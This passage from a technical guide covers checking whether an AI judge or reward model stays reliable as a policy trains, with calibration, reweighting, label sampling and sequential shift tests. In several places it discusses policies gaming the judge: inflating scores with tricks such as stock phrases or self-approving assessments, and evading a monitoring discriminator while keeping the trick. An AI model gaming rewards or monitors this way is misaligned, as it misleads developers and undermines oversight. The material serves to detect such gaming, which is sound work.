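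Which errors matter depends on how the developer uses the judge. A developer who wanted only a ranking would not have been misled, because the unhelpful policy still ranked last despite its inflated score. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt and reward only the differences between them. If the judge overrates all the answers equally, the error cancels. The error does harm if the judge overrates only the answers that contain a trick, so the developer should also compare residuals for answers with and without any suspicious feature.

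Residuals can move away from zero even if the judge scores every text as it did before. Among answers with a given score, the share that people approve of depends partly on how many good answers there are overall. In a separate experiment on pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of calibration pairs in which people preferred the first answer, while the share in the test data was about 51%. The estimate was too low by 0.14 when the calibration share was 30% and too high by 0.14 when it was 70%.

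The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the judge's separate error rates on good and bad answers. Its confidence intervals were about nine times as wide when the two datasets matched, but its average error in the same test was below 0.007. A failed mean-residual test can therefore mean that the policy's quality has changed, rather than that the judge has become worse at telling good answers from bad. Either way, the old calibration no longer gives the right average.

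### Calibration that held as the policy changed

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) followed two judges while a policy trained against them. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics problems for 100 steps and generated 25,600 answers in each run. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, without access to the reference solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted two calibration parameters per judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept those parameters fixed.

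The judge, which had a specially trained output layer, had an expected calibration error of 0.074. This is the average gap between the judge's probability and the share of answers that were correct, after grouping answers by that probability. The error was 0.141 for a comparison judge that used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from next-token predictions. Throughout the run, the first judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy had learned to inflate its scores. A discriminator could probably have told the policy's answers from those of the four calibration models, but nobody ran that test.

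The calibration did not hold everywhere. In another run, the policy practised only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed before. The judge's average probability was then 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A change in the share of correct answers may explain much of this, since 36% of the calibration answers had been correct. If the judge's scores for correct answers and for wrong answers keep the same distributions while that share falls from 36% to 17%, the odds that an answer is correct shrink by a factor of

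(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.36 / 0.64) ≈ 0.36.

An answer with a calibrated probability of 0.50 would then have only a 27% chance of being correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They did not test this on those problems, but 100 labels from the right domain reduced their judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

This is encouraging evidence that a judge can remain reliable when the policy changes, but it comes from one training run per judge with one small policy. The researchers also work for the company that built the better judge. A judge of essays or advice might be easier to exploit than a judge of mathematics, which has answer keys.

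### Looking for harm without new labels

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test for shifts that may make a classifier less accurate. Detectron needs no labels for the new data. It trains other classifiers to fit the original labelled data equally well and checks whether they can disagree about the new data. If they can, the labelled data do not determine how to classify the new items, and we have less reason to trust the original classifier on them.

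For a judge that gives verdicts such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", the procedure would run as follows.

1. Train a second judge on the original labelled data, and also reward it for disagreeing with the first judge on a sample of n new texts. Give each disagreement a weight of 1/(n + 1), so that disagreeing on every new text is worth less than one more correct verdict on the labelled data.
2. Set aside the new texts on which the two judges disagree, and train another judge to disagree on the rest. Stop after at most five such judges.
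3. Record the share of new texts on which any of them disagreed with the first judge.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times on unused texts from the original source, with n texts each time. Report a harmful shift if the share for the new texts is above the 95th percentile of these results.

A second version uses the entropy of the judges' averaged predictions, which is high when the judges disagree or are uncertain. Ginsberg and colleagues compared both versions with a classifier two-sample test on three datasets where a shift had lowered a model's accuracy. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test detected the shift at the 5% level. The Detectron figures are for the entropy version.

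| Dataset | Test | 10 new items | 20 new items | 50 new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected again by a similar method | Two-sample | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| | Detectron | 35 | 56 | 92 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | Two-sample | 11 | 59 | 59 |
| | Detectron | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Heart disease records from other health systems | Two-sample | 15 | 51 | 98 |
| | Detectron | 45 | 88 | 100 |

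Detectron did better than the two-sample test in every comparison, but all the samples were small, which left the two-sample test little to train on. On the heart disease records, the two-sample test did almost as well with 50 items. A developer can easily generate thousands of policy outputs, so an advantage in small samples matters less for a judge. Whether Detectron ignores harmless shifts matters more, and these three comparisons don't show that because all the shifts were harmful.

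Detectron might report a harmful shift even when the original judge ignores the feature that changed. For example, a flexible judge could learn to reverse its verdict whenever an answer begins "Great question!", without changing its verdicts on calibration text that never contains the phrase. Ginsberg and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to features that distinguish the two sources. They also warn that it can miss harmful shifts if the labelled data don't constrain the classifier enough, because the new classifiers can then disagree about familiar items as well.

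Detectron also requires a judge that the developer can retrain, so it can't be used with a general-purpose model that is available only through a provider's interface. It assumes that people would still label any given text the same way. The experiments used only images and tables of numbers. Detectron may be most useful for finding texts to label, because in the photograph experiment, the first items on which the classifiers disagreed tended to be ones the original classifier got wrong.

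### Reweighting the old labels

The discriminator itself can help estimate the judge's agreement on new outputs from the labels that already exist. The method gives more weight to calibration texts that resemble the current policy's outputs. Let f(t) be the discriminator's probability that text t came from the policy sample. With equal sample sizes and an accurate f, each text's weight is the density ratio:

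w(t) = Q(t)/P(t) = f(t) / [1 − f(t)].

The estimated agreement is the sum of the weights of the texts on which the judge and the raters agreed, divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose a developer has 400 calibration texts. The judge is correct on 90% of the 360 written in one style and 60% of the 40 written in another, so its overall accuracy is (324 + 24)/400 = 87%. The current policy uses the two styles equally often.

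| Style | Calibration texts | Judge accuracy | Share under P | Share under Q | f | Weight per text | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 360 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.556 | 200 |
| Rare | 40 | 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 5 | 200 |

Each style now has half the total weight, so estimated accuracy falls to (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 75%. The estimate is also less precise, because half of it depends on 40 texts. A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size:

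ESS = (Σw)² / Σw² = 400² / (360 × 0.556² + 40 × 5²) ≈ 144.

The 400 weighted texts are about as informative as 144 unweighted ones. The standard error rises from 1.7 points to about 4, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 67% to 83%. The estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the old figure of 87% no longer applies.

The weights depend on the discriminator's exact probabilities, not just on whether they are above one half. If an overconfident discriminator gave the rare style a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.833, each of those texts would have a weight of 19, and estimated accuracy would fall to 66%. The developer can check for this problem by averaging the weights over the calibration text. The average should be close to 1, but here it would be 2.4. To reduce overconfidence, the developer should score each text with a discriminator trained on other texts and check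 its probabilities on held-out data.

Weighting also corrects only for differences that the discriminator has learned. If the policy's outputs have changed in both length and use of invented sources, weights from a discriminator that uses only length will not correct for the change in invented sources.

### Where the samples do not overlap

Weights only change how much each calibration text counts, so they can't make up for a kind of text that is missing. Suppose 20% of the current policy's answers are refusals that cite an invented rule, which the early checkpoint never wrote, and the other 80% have not changed. An ideal discriminator gives every calibration text the same weight, 0.8, so the effective sample size is the full 400 and the weighted estimate of agreement is still 87%. But none of the labeled texts is a refusal of this kind, so true agreement could be anywhere from 0.8 × 0.87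 ≈ 70%, if the judge is wrong about all of the refusals, to about 90%, if it is right about all of them.

Landesberg and Narayan tried to estimate each policy's quality by reweighting the base policy's answers, with weights computed from the models' probabilities. For the three policies that really differed from the base, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual one. Smoothing the weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the estimates still put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Generating new answers from each policy and scoring them with the calibrated judge gave the right order 94% of the time.

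Their explanation is poor coverage. Take any kind of answer that has share α under the new policy and share β in the n calibration texts. If the labels for such answers have a standard deviation of at least σ, the standard error of the weighted estimate is at least

σα / √(βn).

In the example with two styles, the rare style has α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and σ = 0.49, so the standard error is at least 3.9 points. If only 4 of the 400 texts were in that style, instead of 40, the standard error would be at least 12 points. Smoothing the weights makes them more even, but it doesn't add texts in the rare style.

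Faulty probabilities were probably another cause. The clone was the same model as the base, so its effective sample size should have been close to 100%, but before smoothing it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan could not separate the effects of the two problems. Weights from a discriminator would avoid the faulty probabilities but not the missing texts.

The calibration and policy samples overlap less as texts get longer. On long answers, a good discriminator gives nearly every text a probability close to 0 or 1, so a few calibration texts receive most of the weight. The developer can increase the overlap by restricting the discriminator to a few features likely to affect the judge, such as length, formatting and topic, but the estimate then ignores any other feature that matters. The developer can check overlap directly by counting the policy texts with f above 0.95, which are estimated to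 be more than 19 times as likely under the current policy as in the calibration text. If there are many, the developer should get new labels for them instead of relying on weights.

### Reweighting the judge's training data

Ackermann and colleagues use density ratios to repair the judge, a reward model, rather than to evaluate it. They multiply each labelled pair's contribution to the reward model's training loss by

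w = [π_new(y₁ | x) × π_new(y₂ | x)] / [π_old(y₁ | x) × π_old(y₂ | x)],

where y₁ and y₂ are the two responses to prompt x. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to write then count for more. The method requires no new labels, and the developer repeats it after each stage of policy training. In theory, with unlimited data, it gives the best reward model of its type for the current policy's outputs. With limited data, the bound on its error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

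The researchers tested the method on summarising online posts, using a larger reward model in place of people to judge the summaries. A one-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries after ordinary training and 73.6% after training with the corrected method, averaged over three random seeds. But the method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, by measuring distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. An ablation with a single seed separated the effects of the two changes.

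| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| New penalty, original reward model | 67.5% |
| New penalty and reweighted reward model, two stages | 68.6% |
| New penalty and reweighted reward model, three stages | 71.7% |

The new penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain, and it is unclear how much of the rest comes from the weights. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised the ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into a weight of about 1.014. Because the weights are so close to 1, some of the improvement may come from retraining the reward model.

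The correction also requires the original policy's probabilities. If the original model is gone, a discriminator's density ratio could replace them, but Ackermann and colleagues did not try this. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the ratio always exists in theory. But a finite set of labelled pairs may contain no example of a new trick, and then reweighting can't train the reward model to penalise it.

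### Choosing texts for new labels

When the policy writes answers unlike any in the calibration text, the developer needs new labels, and what those labels can show depends on how the developer chooses the texts. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the items that the discriminator most confidently assigns to the new data. If the judge is often wrong about them, the shift may be harmful. This is a good way to find a problem quickly, but not to estimate its size. In the example with two styles, the method would select only texts in the rare style and give an accuracy of 60%, although the judge's overall accuracy on the policy's outputs is 75%.

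A random sample of policy outputs avoids this bias, but it may contain few of the texts that worry the developer. A compromise is to sample suspicious texts at a higher rate and correct for it afterwards. Let eᵢ be the probability that text i is chosen for labelling, and let aᵢ be 1 if the judge agrees with the rater and 0 if not. For a pool of N policy texts, the estimate

Â = (1/N) × Σ aᵢ/eᵢ, summed over the labelled texts,

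is unbiased if the developer knows every eᵢ and none is zero.

Suppose the discriminator marks 100 of 2,000 policy texts as very unlike the calibration text. The developer has people label all 100, plus a random 100 of the other 1,900. The judge agrees with the human labels on 40 texts in the first group and 85 in the second. Agreement across the 200 labelled texts is 62.5%, which is far too low an estimate for the pool because the marked texts are half of the labelled sample but only 5% of the pool. Each labelled text in the second group represents 19 texts, so the corrected estimate is (40 + 85 × 19)/2,000 ≈ 82.8%.

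This design is less precise than a simple random sample of 200, with a standard error of about 3.4 points instead of 2.7. But the simple sample would include only about ten of the suspicious texts, too few to show reliably that the judge is wrong about most of them. The developer can also group texts in other ways, for example by whether they contain a feature that raised the judge's scores when added to a text, as long as every text has some chance of selection.

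The judge's scores on unlabelled texts can make the estimate more precise. Landesberg and Narayan predict the human score of every policy text from its judge score, average the predictions, and then add a correction from the labelled texts:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ predictionᵢ + (1/N) × Σ (human scoreᵢ − predictionᵢ)/eᵢ.

The first sum covers all N texts and the second only the labelled ones. If the predictions average 0.80 and the second term is −0.06, the estimate is 0.74. The second term removes the prediction model's average error, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not biased. The prediction for a labelled text should come from a model that was not trained on that text's label.

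The developer should fix the selection probabilities before labelling begins and draw the texts at random within each group. Raters should not know which group a text belongs to or how the judge scored it. If raters skip difficult texts, the planned probabilities no longer apply, so it is better to send those texts to another rater than to replace them with easier ones. Mixing in some of the original calibration texts also helps, because a change in how people label those would suggest a change in the raters rather than the policy. If the developer uses some of the new labels to retrain or recalibrate the judge, they need to set others aside to measure whether it has improved.

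## Setting an alarm level and repeating the test during training

Few developers can afford new human labels every few hundred training steps. The two-sample test takes little enough compute to run throughout training, and it can show when new labels are worth buying. This requires an alarm level, and "better than chance" is a poor one. Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuning more often than not after only 42 steps, so an alarm set at chance would probably go off early in every run and stay on.

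### A ladder of reference accuracies

The developer can choose a better alarm level by measuring how easily the discriminator separates the calibration text from samples whose status is known. The table gives invented results for the running example.

| Sample compared with the calibration text | Accuracy | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, new random seeds | 50% | Nothing has changed |
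| Early checkpoint, different decoding settings | 57% | The model has not changed |
| Checkpoint from step 300 | 68% | The judge agreed with people on 86% of 400 new labels |
| Current checkpoint | 80% | Nobody has checked the judge |

The decoding comparison shows how much the classifier's accuracy can rise without any training. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it rose by up to about ten points. The checkpoint from step 300 is the most useful reference, because the judge's agreement with people there was still close to the original 87%. An alarm set at 68% would sound when the policy has moved further from the calibration text than any checkpoint on which people have checked the judge. The developer would then have people label some of the current checkpoint's answers. If the judge still agreed with them about as often as before, the alarm level would rise to 80%. In the running example,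 agreement has fallen to 69%, so the developer should repair the judge and keep the alarm at 68%.

The judge may be unreliable even when the discriminator's accuracy is below 68%. For example, the checkpoint from step 300 might differ from the early one mainly in formatting, while a later checkpoint with the same discriminator accuracy cites invented sources. Training a discriminator to separate the step 300 outputs from the later ones would help reveal this difference.

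Reference accuracies are comparable only if the discriminator, the number of training texts and the length of the texts stay the same. They are also estimates. Suppose the 68% comes from 2,000 test texts and a new checkpoint scores 71% on another 2,000. The difference is about three standard errors if the developer treats 68% as exact, but about two if the developer allows for sampling error in both figures.

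Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, chose tolerances in much the same way. They scored two models' answers for toxicity and measured the largest difference in average output that a small neural network could produce between the two sets of scores. Changing the sampling settings of Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a distance of 0.0038. A version fine-tuned by another developer to refuse less was twenty times as far away, at 0.076. The researchers were surprised that a version fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks, including describing code and detecting stereotypes, was even further away. A developer should therefore measure the reference points rather than guess their order.

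### Testing against a tolerance

A reference point can also serve as the null hypothesis. The test then asks whether the difference between the sources exceeds a stated tolerance δ, not whether it exceeds zero. Chen and Lei define the difference as

ρ = (AUC of the best possible discriminator) − ½.

The test rejects the null hypothesis ρ ≤ δ at the 5% level if

(measured AUC − ½ − δ) / (standard error) > 1.645.

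Suppose the AUC is 0.60 on 1,000 test texts from each source, with a standard error of 0.013. For a tolerance of 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.05/0.013 ≈ 3.8, so the test rejects. For a tolerance of 0.09 it does not. Chen and Lei suggest reporting the smallest tolerance that the test would not reject,

δ_min = measured AUC − ½ − 1.645 × (standard error),

or zero if this is negative. Here it is about 0.079, which is also a 95% lower confidence bound on ρ. Readers can compare it with whatever tolerance they prefer. Chen and Lei devised the method to evaluate classifiers, and its use on policy outputs is an extension.

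The same idea works with accuracy. If the tolerated accuracy is 60%, a test on 2,000 texts should reject only above about 61.8%.

A developer could instead set the tolerance using total variation distance (TV), which limits how much the judge's agreement with people can change. If the developer accepts a fall in agreement of at most five percentage points, the tolerance is a TV of 0.05, or a classifier accuracy of 52.5%. Training is likely to pass that level quickly, and most shifts that large do far less harm than the bound allows, so a measured reference point is usually more practical.

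A weak discriminator can make this test miss differences larger than the tolerance, but it does not cause false alarms, because its true AUC cannot exceed that of the best possible discriminator.

### Checking many times

If a developer tests 20 checkpoints at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Testing each checkpoint at 0.05/20 = 0.0025 keeps this probability to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. With 2,000 test texts and a null hypothesis of no difference, the accuracy needed for an alarm rises from 51.8% to 53.1%. If the developer doesn't know how long training will last, they can test the first checkpoint at a level of 0.025 and halve the level for each later one. The levels never add up to more than 0.05, but the tests soon have little power to detect a change.

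A developer can also set the threshold by simulation. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran a monitor over 50 streams of ordinary data, recorded the highest value of its statistic in each, and set the alarm at the 97th percentile of those maxima. A developer checking a judge could simulate the whole schedule of 20 checks with new samples from the early checkpoint and use the highest accuracy from each simulated run. This accounts for any dependence between the checks. But 50 runs are too few for a precise threshold, because the 97th percentile depends on only the two or three highest values.

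### Testing by betting

A betting test lets the developer look at the result after every text, for as long as training lasts. It begins with an imaginary wealth of 1. The discriminator guesses the source of the next text, and the developer stakes a fraction λ of the wealth on that guess. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 − λ. If the sources have the same distribution, the guess is right half the time, and the expected multiplier is

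½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1.

No betting strategy can then make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, and that limit of 5% holds for the entire run, however often the developer checks.

If the discriminator is right 60% of the time and λ is 0.2, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

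0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per text, using natural logarithms. Since log 20 is about 3.0, the alarm sounds after about 150 texts. Individual runs vary a good deal, and roughly 220 texts are needed for 80% of them to reach an alarm. A test with a fixed sample size needs only 153 for the same power, but the developer may look at its result only once.

The best stake for an accuracy p is λ = 2p − 1. If the discriminator is 52% accurate, a stake of 0.2 is too high, and the wealth would tend to shrink. With a stake of 0.04, the alarm would sound after about 3,700 texts. A poor stake never raises the false-alarm rate, but it can keep the test from detecting a real shift. The developer can adjust the stake as results come in, as long as they set each stake before the next guess.

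A tolerance changes only the multipliers. If the tolerance is 55% and the bet is on 60% accuracy, a correct guess multiplies the wealth by 0.60/0.55 and a wrong one by 0.40/0.45. The expected multiplier is 1 at an accuracy of 55% and less than 1 at lower accuracies. At a true accuracy of 60%, the alarm now takes about 590 texts to go off.

The guarantee depends on several conditions.

- The discriminator must make its guess before it has trained on the text.
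- Each text must be new.
- Given everything that came before, the next text must be equally likely to come from either source. If 100 calibration texts came first, a discriminator that always guessed "calibration" would turn a wealth of 1 into more than 20 after only 17 texts.
- Several responses to one prompt should count as one bet. With matched prompts, the discriminator can guess which of two answers came from the policy.

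The test takes longer to detect a change that begins late. At λ = 0.2, 500 texts from an unchanged policy reduce the logarithm of the wealth by about 10. If accuracy then rises to 60%, the test needs about 650 more texts to raise an alarm, compared with 150 if the change had begun at the start. Starting a new bet at intervals avoids this delay, but the bets must share the false-alarm allowance. Leong ran 50 bets at a time, starting one at every step, and raised the alarm threshold for each from 20 to 1,000. On streams without a shift, this version gave false alarms 0.0% to 1.0% of the time, depending on the classifier. Leong measured these rates on streams of limited length and did not prove that they hold for longer ones.

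### Sequential tests that train a classifier

*E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) applies the betting idea to the classifier two-sample test, with data arriving in batches. For each batch, the test takes the probability that a classifier trained on earlier batches gives to the true sources. It divides this by the highest probability that any model consistent with the null hypothesis could give, even one fitted to that same batch. The wealth is the product of these ratios over all batches. In a balanced batch, each text multiplies the wealth by twice the probability that the classifier gave to its true source. A classifier that always guesses with 60% confidence therefore multiplies the wealth by 1.2 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, as in the bet above. One that is 95% confident multiplies it by 1.9 or 0.1, so the test uses the classifier's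 confidence as well as its guesses.

After testing a batch, the method adds it to the training data and updates the classifier. Every batch after the first is therefore used for testing and then for training, whereas a standard split uses each text for either training or testing. In the reported experiments, this gave more power than the standard split, with a false-alarm rate well below the chosen level.

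*Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, by Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023), trains the network to make the wealth grow as fast as possible, without treating the task as classification. Each round pairs a text x from one source with a text y from the other and multiplies the wealth by

1 + g(y) − g(x),

where g is the network's output, kept strictly between −½ and ½. If the sources are the same, swapping x and y changes nothing, so the expected multiplier is again 1. The test is certain to detect any fixed difference eventually, as long as the network's average growth in log wealth does not shrink to zero too quickly. A policy in training is a moving target, so that promise of eventual detection does not strictly apply to it. The limit on false alarms does.

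### Trials on language models and safety classifiers

Richter and colleagues added a tolerance to this second test by dividing the multiplier for each prompt by e^ε, where ε is the largest distance they would accept. Their experiments are the closest published trial of such a test on changing language models. For every prompt, the original and altered models each generated a new answer, and the test compared the two answers' behaviour scores.

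The researchers first used no tolerance and compared three chat models with checkpoints fine-tuned to remove their safety training. At the 5% significance level, with up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of trials. When both sets of answers came from the same model with different random seeds, false alarms stayed below 5%. When the researchers set the tolerance to the size of the shift caused by changing the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 they had fine-tuned on other tasks.

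A second experiment used a tolerance of 0.0072, the distance in translation quality produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test still distinguished a stronger translation model from Llama 3 in nearly every trial after 100 samples.

Because this test compares only scores, it misses any change in the texts that doesn't affect the chosen score. Richter and colleagues also warn that it is not designed for isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger. The judge's own score is unsuitable during training because training is supposed to raise it, so the alarm would sound when training succeeds as well as when it fails.

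Leong tested repeated monitoring on four safety classifiers, models that flag harmful prompts. The monitor used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a window of the most recent 100 or 200 classifier scores with a frozen reference set. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The 800 runs covered every combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds.

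Leong counted a detection only if the alarm sounded after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. By that standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so the 106 failures were all false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. The false-alarm rate on unshifted streams ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another. These estimates are not fully independent, because some of the same prompts were also used to set the thresholds.

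When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture of ordinary ones that included creative writing, code and long conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%. A developer checking a judge could also get more false alarms if the training prompts become more varied, unless both samples are responses to matched prompts.

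The betting test detected sudden changes no faster than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor. With the same 500 reference scores, the betting test took an average of 35.7 steps and the monitor took 27.5. In a separate simulation of a small, persistent change, a method that adds up small deviations over time detected the change after about 930 steps when 4% of inputs had shifted. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected the change reliably only when at least 20% had shifted. However, the cumulative method's false-alarm rate on mixed harmless prompts was about 7% in one run and 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

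The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so they were easier to tell apart than outputs from two checkpoints of one policy would be. The study also measured how well the monitor detected a change in scores, not whether the classifiers had become less accurate. Its false-alarm results are probably more useful than its detection results to someone monitoring a judge, because they show how far the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the intended one.

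### The supply of calibration text

Each new check needs calibration text, and the supply is limited. Suppose the developer in the running example keeps 1,000 calibration texts for testing and divides them among 20 checks, so that each check has 50 calibration texts and 50 policy texts. The classifier's true accuracy must then be about 62% for a check to detect a shift with 80% power at the 5% level, compared with 52.8% for a single check that uses all the texts.

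Using all 1,000 texts every time makes the checks dependent. If those texts include unusually few long answers, a discriminator that relies on length will do slightly too well at every check, so false alarms tend to come in runs. Dividing the significance level by 20 still controls false alarms, but the guarantee for a betting test fails because the results of earlier bets help predict later ones.

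Leong's simulations suggest that a small reference sample can raise the false-alarm rate. One betting test, designed to keep that rate at or below 5%, compared new scores with a reference mean. When the test used the true mean, the rate was between 0.0% and 0.8%. Estimating the mean from 500 scores raised the rate to between 1.0% and 4.5%, close to the limit in the worst case. With 2,000 scores, the rate was between 0.2% and 2.2%.

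A developer who has kept the checkpoint that wrote the calibration text can use it to generate fresh unlabelled text for every check, as Richter and colleagues did with the original model. This text needs the same precautions about prompts, decoding settings and annotators' selection as any other sample. If several models wrote the calibration text, the fresh sample needs the same mixture of models.

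### Frozen and retrained discriminators

A developer can train the discriminator once and keep using it. This saves training texts and makes the accuracies easy to compare over time, because only the policy changes. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, by Hsu and Shekhar (2026), gives conditions under which such a test works. They train a classifier on stored examples from a normal source and one or more alternatives, then bet on its guesses about a new stream. The classifier must be "separable", meaning it gives texts from each source the correct label more often than any other label. Sources that are more alike need more stored examples. The test can tolerate mismatch between the stored examples and the new stream up to a limit set by how well the classifier separates the stored sources.

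For a judge, the stored alternatives could be outputs from earlier policies that had learned known tricks, such as adding assessments that approve their own work. The classifier could then detect those tricks without using more calibration text, but it may miss a trick that none of the stored policies used.

Detectors of machine-written text are also weaker on unfamiliar material, and Shen and colleagues found that training on several benchmarks together did not fix this. Outputs from successive checkpoints of one policy will usually be more alike than those benchmarks, so the problem should be smaller, but the classifier could still miss a new pattern that appears suddenly.

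Retraining the discriminator on current outputs lets it learn new differences but uses up test texts. Testing each batch before training on it reduces this loss, and storing an early checkpoint avoids most of the rest. A sensible arrangement is to run a frozen discriminator at every check and a retrained one less often, each with half of the false-alarm allowance.

### When the discriminator becomes part of training

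Subtracting the discriminator's score from the policy's reward may keep the policy close to the calibration text, but the same discriminator can then no longer serve as an independent check. Training now rewards the policy for answers that the discriminator misclassifies as calibration text. If the discriminator's accuracy falls from 70% to 52%, the policy may have returned to familiar behaviour, or it may have dropped only the phrases that the discriminator detected while keeping the trick that misleads the judge. Wu and Choudhury's DIAL method raises a similar problem on the judge's side. It trains the reward model to defeat the critic, so the critic's failure is weak evidence of how far the policy has moved.

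The developer can keep a separate discriminator for monitoring, trained on different texts and preferably on different features, and leave its results out of the reward. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy creates a milder version of the same problem, since the lowest of 20 results is partly luck. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on unused texts gives a fairer figure.
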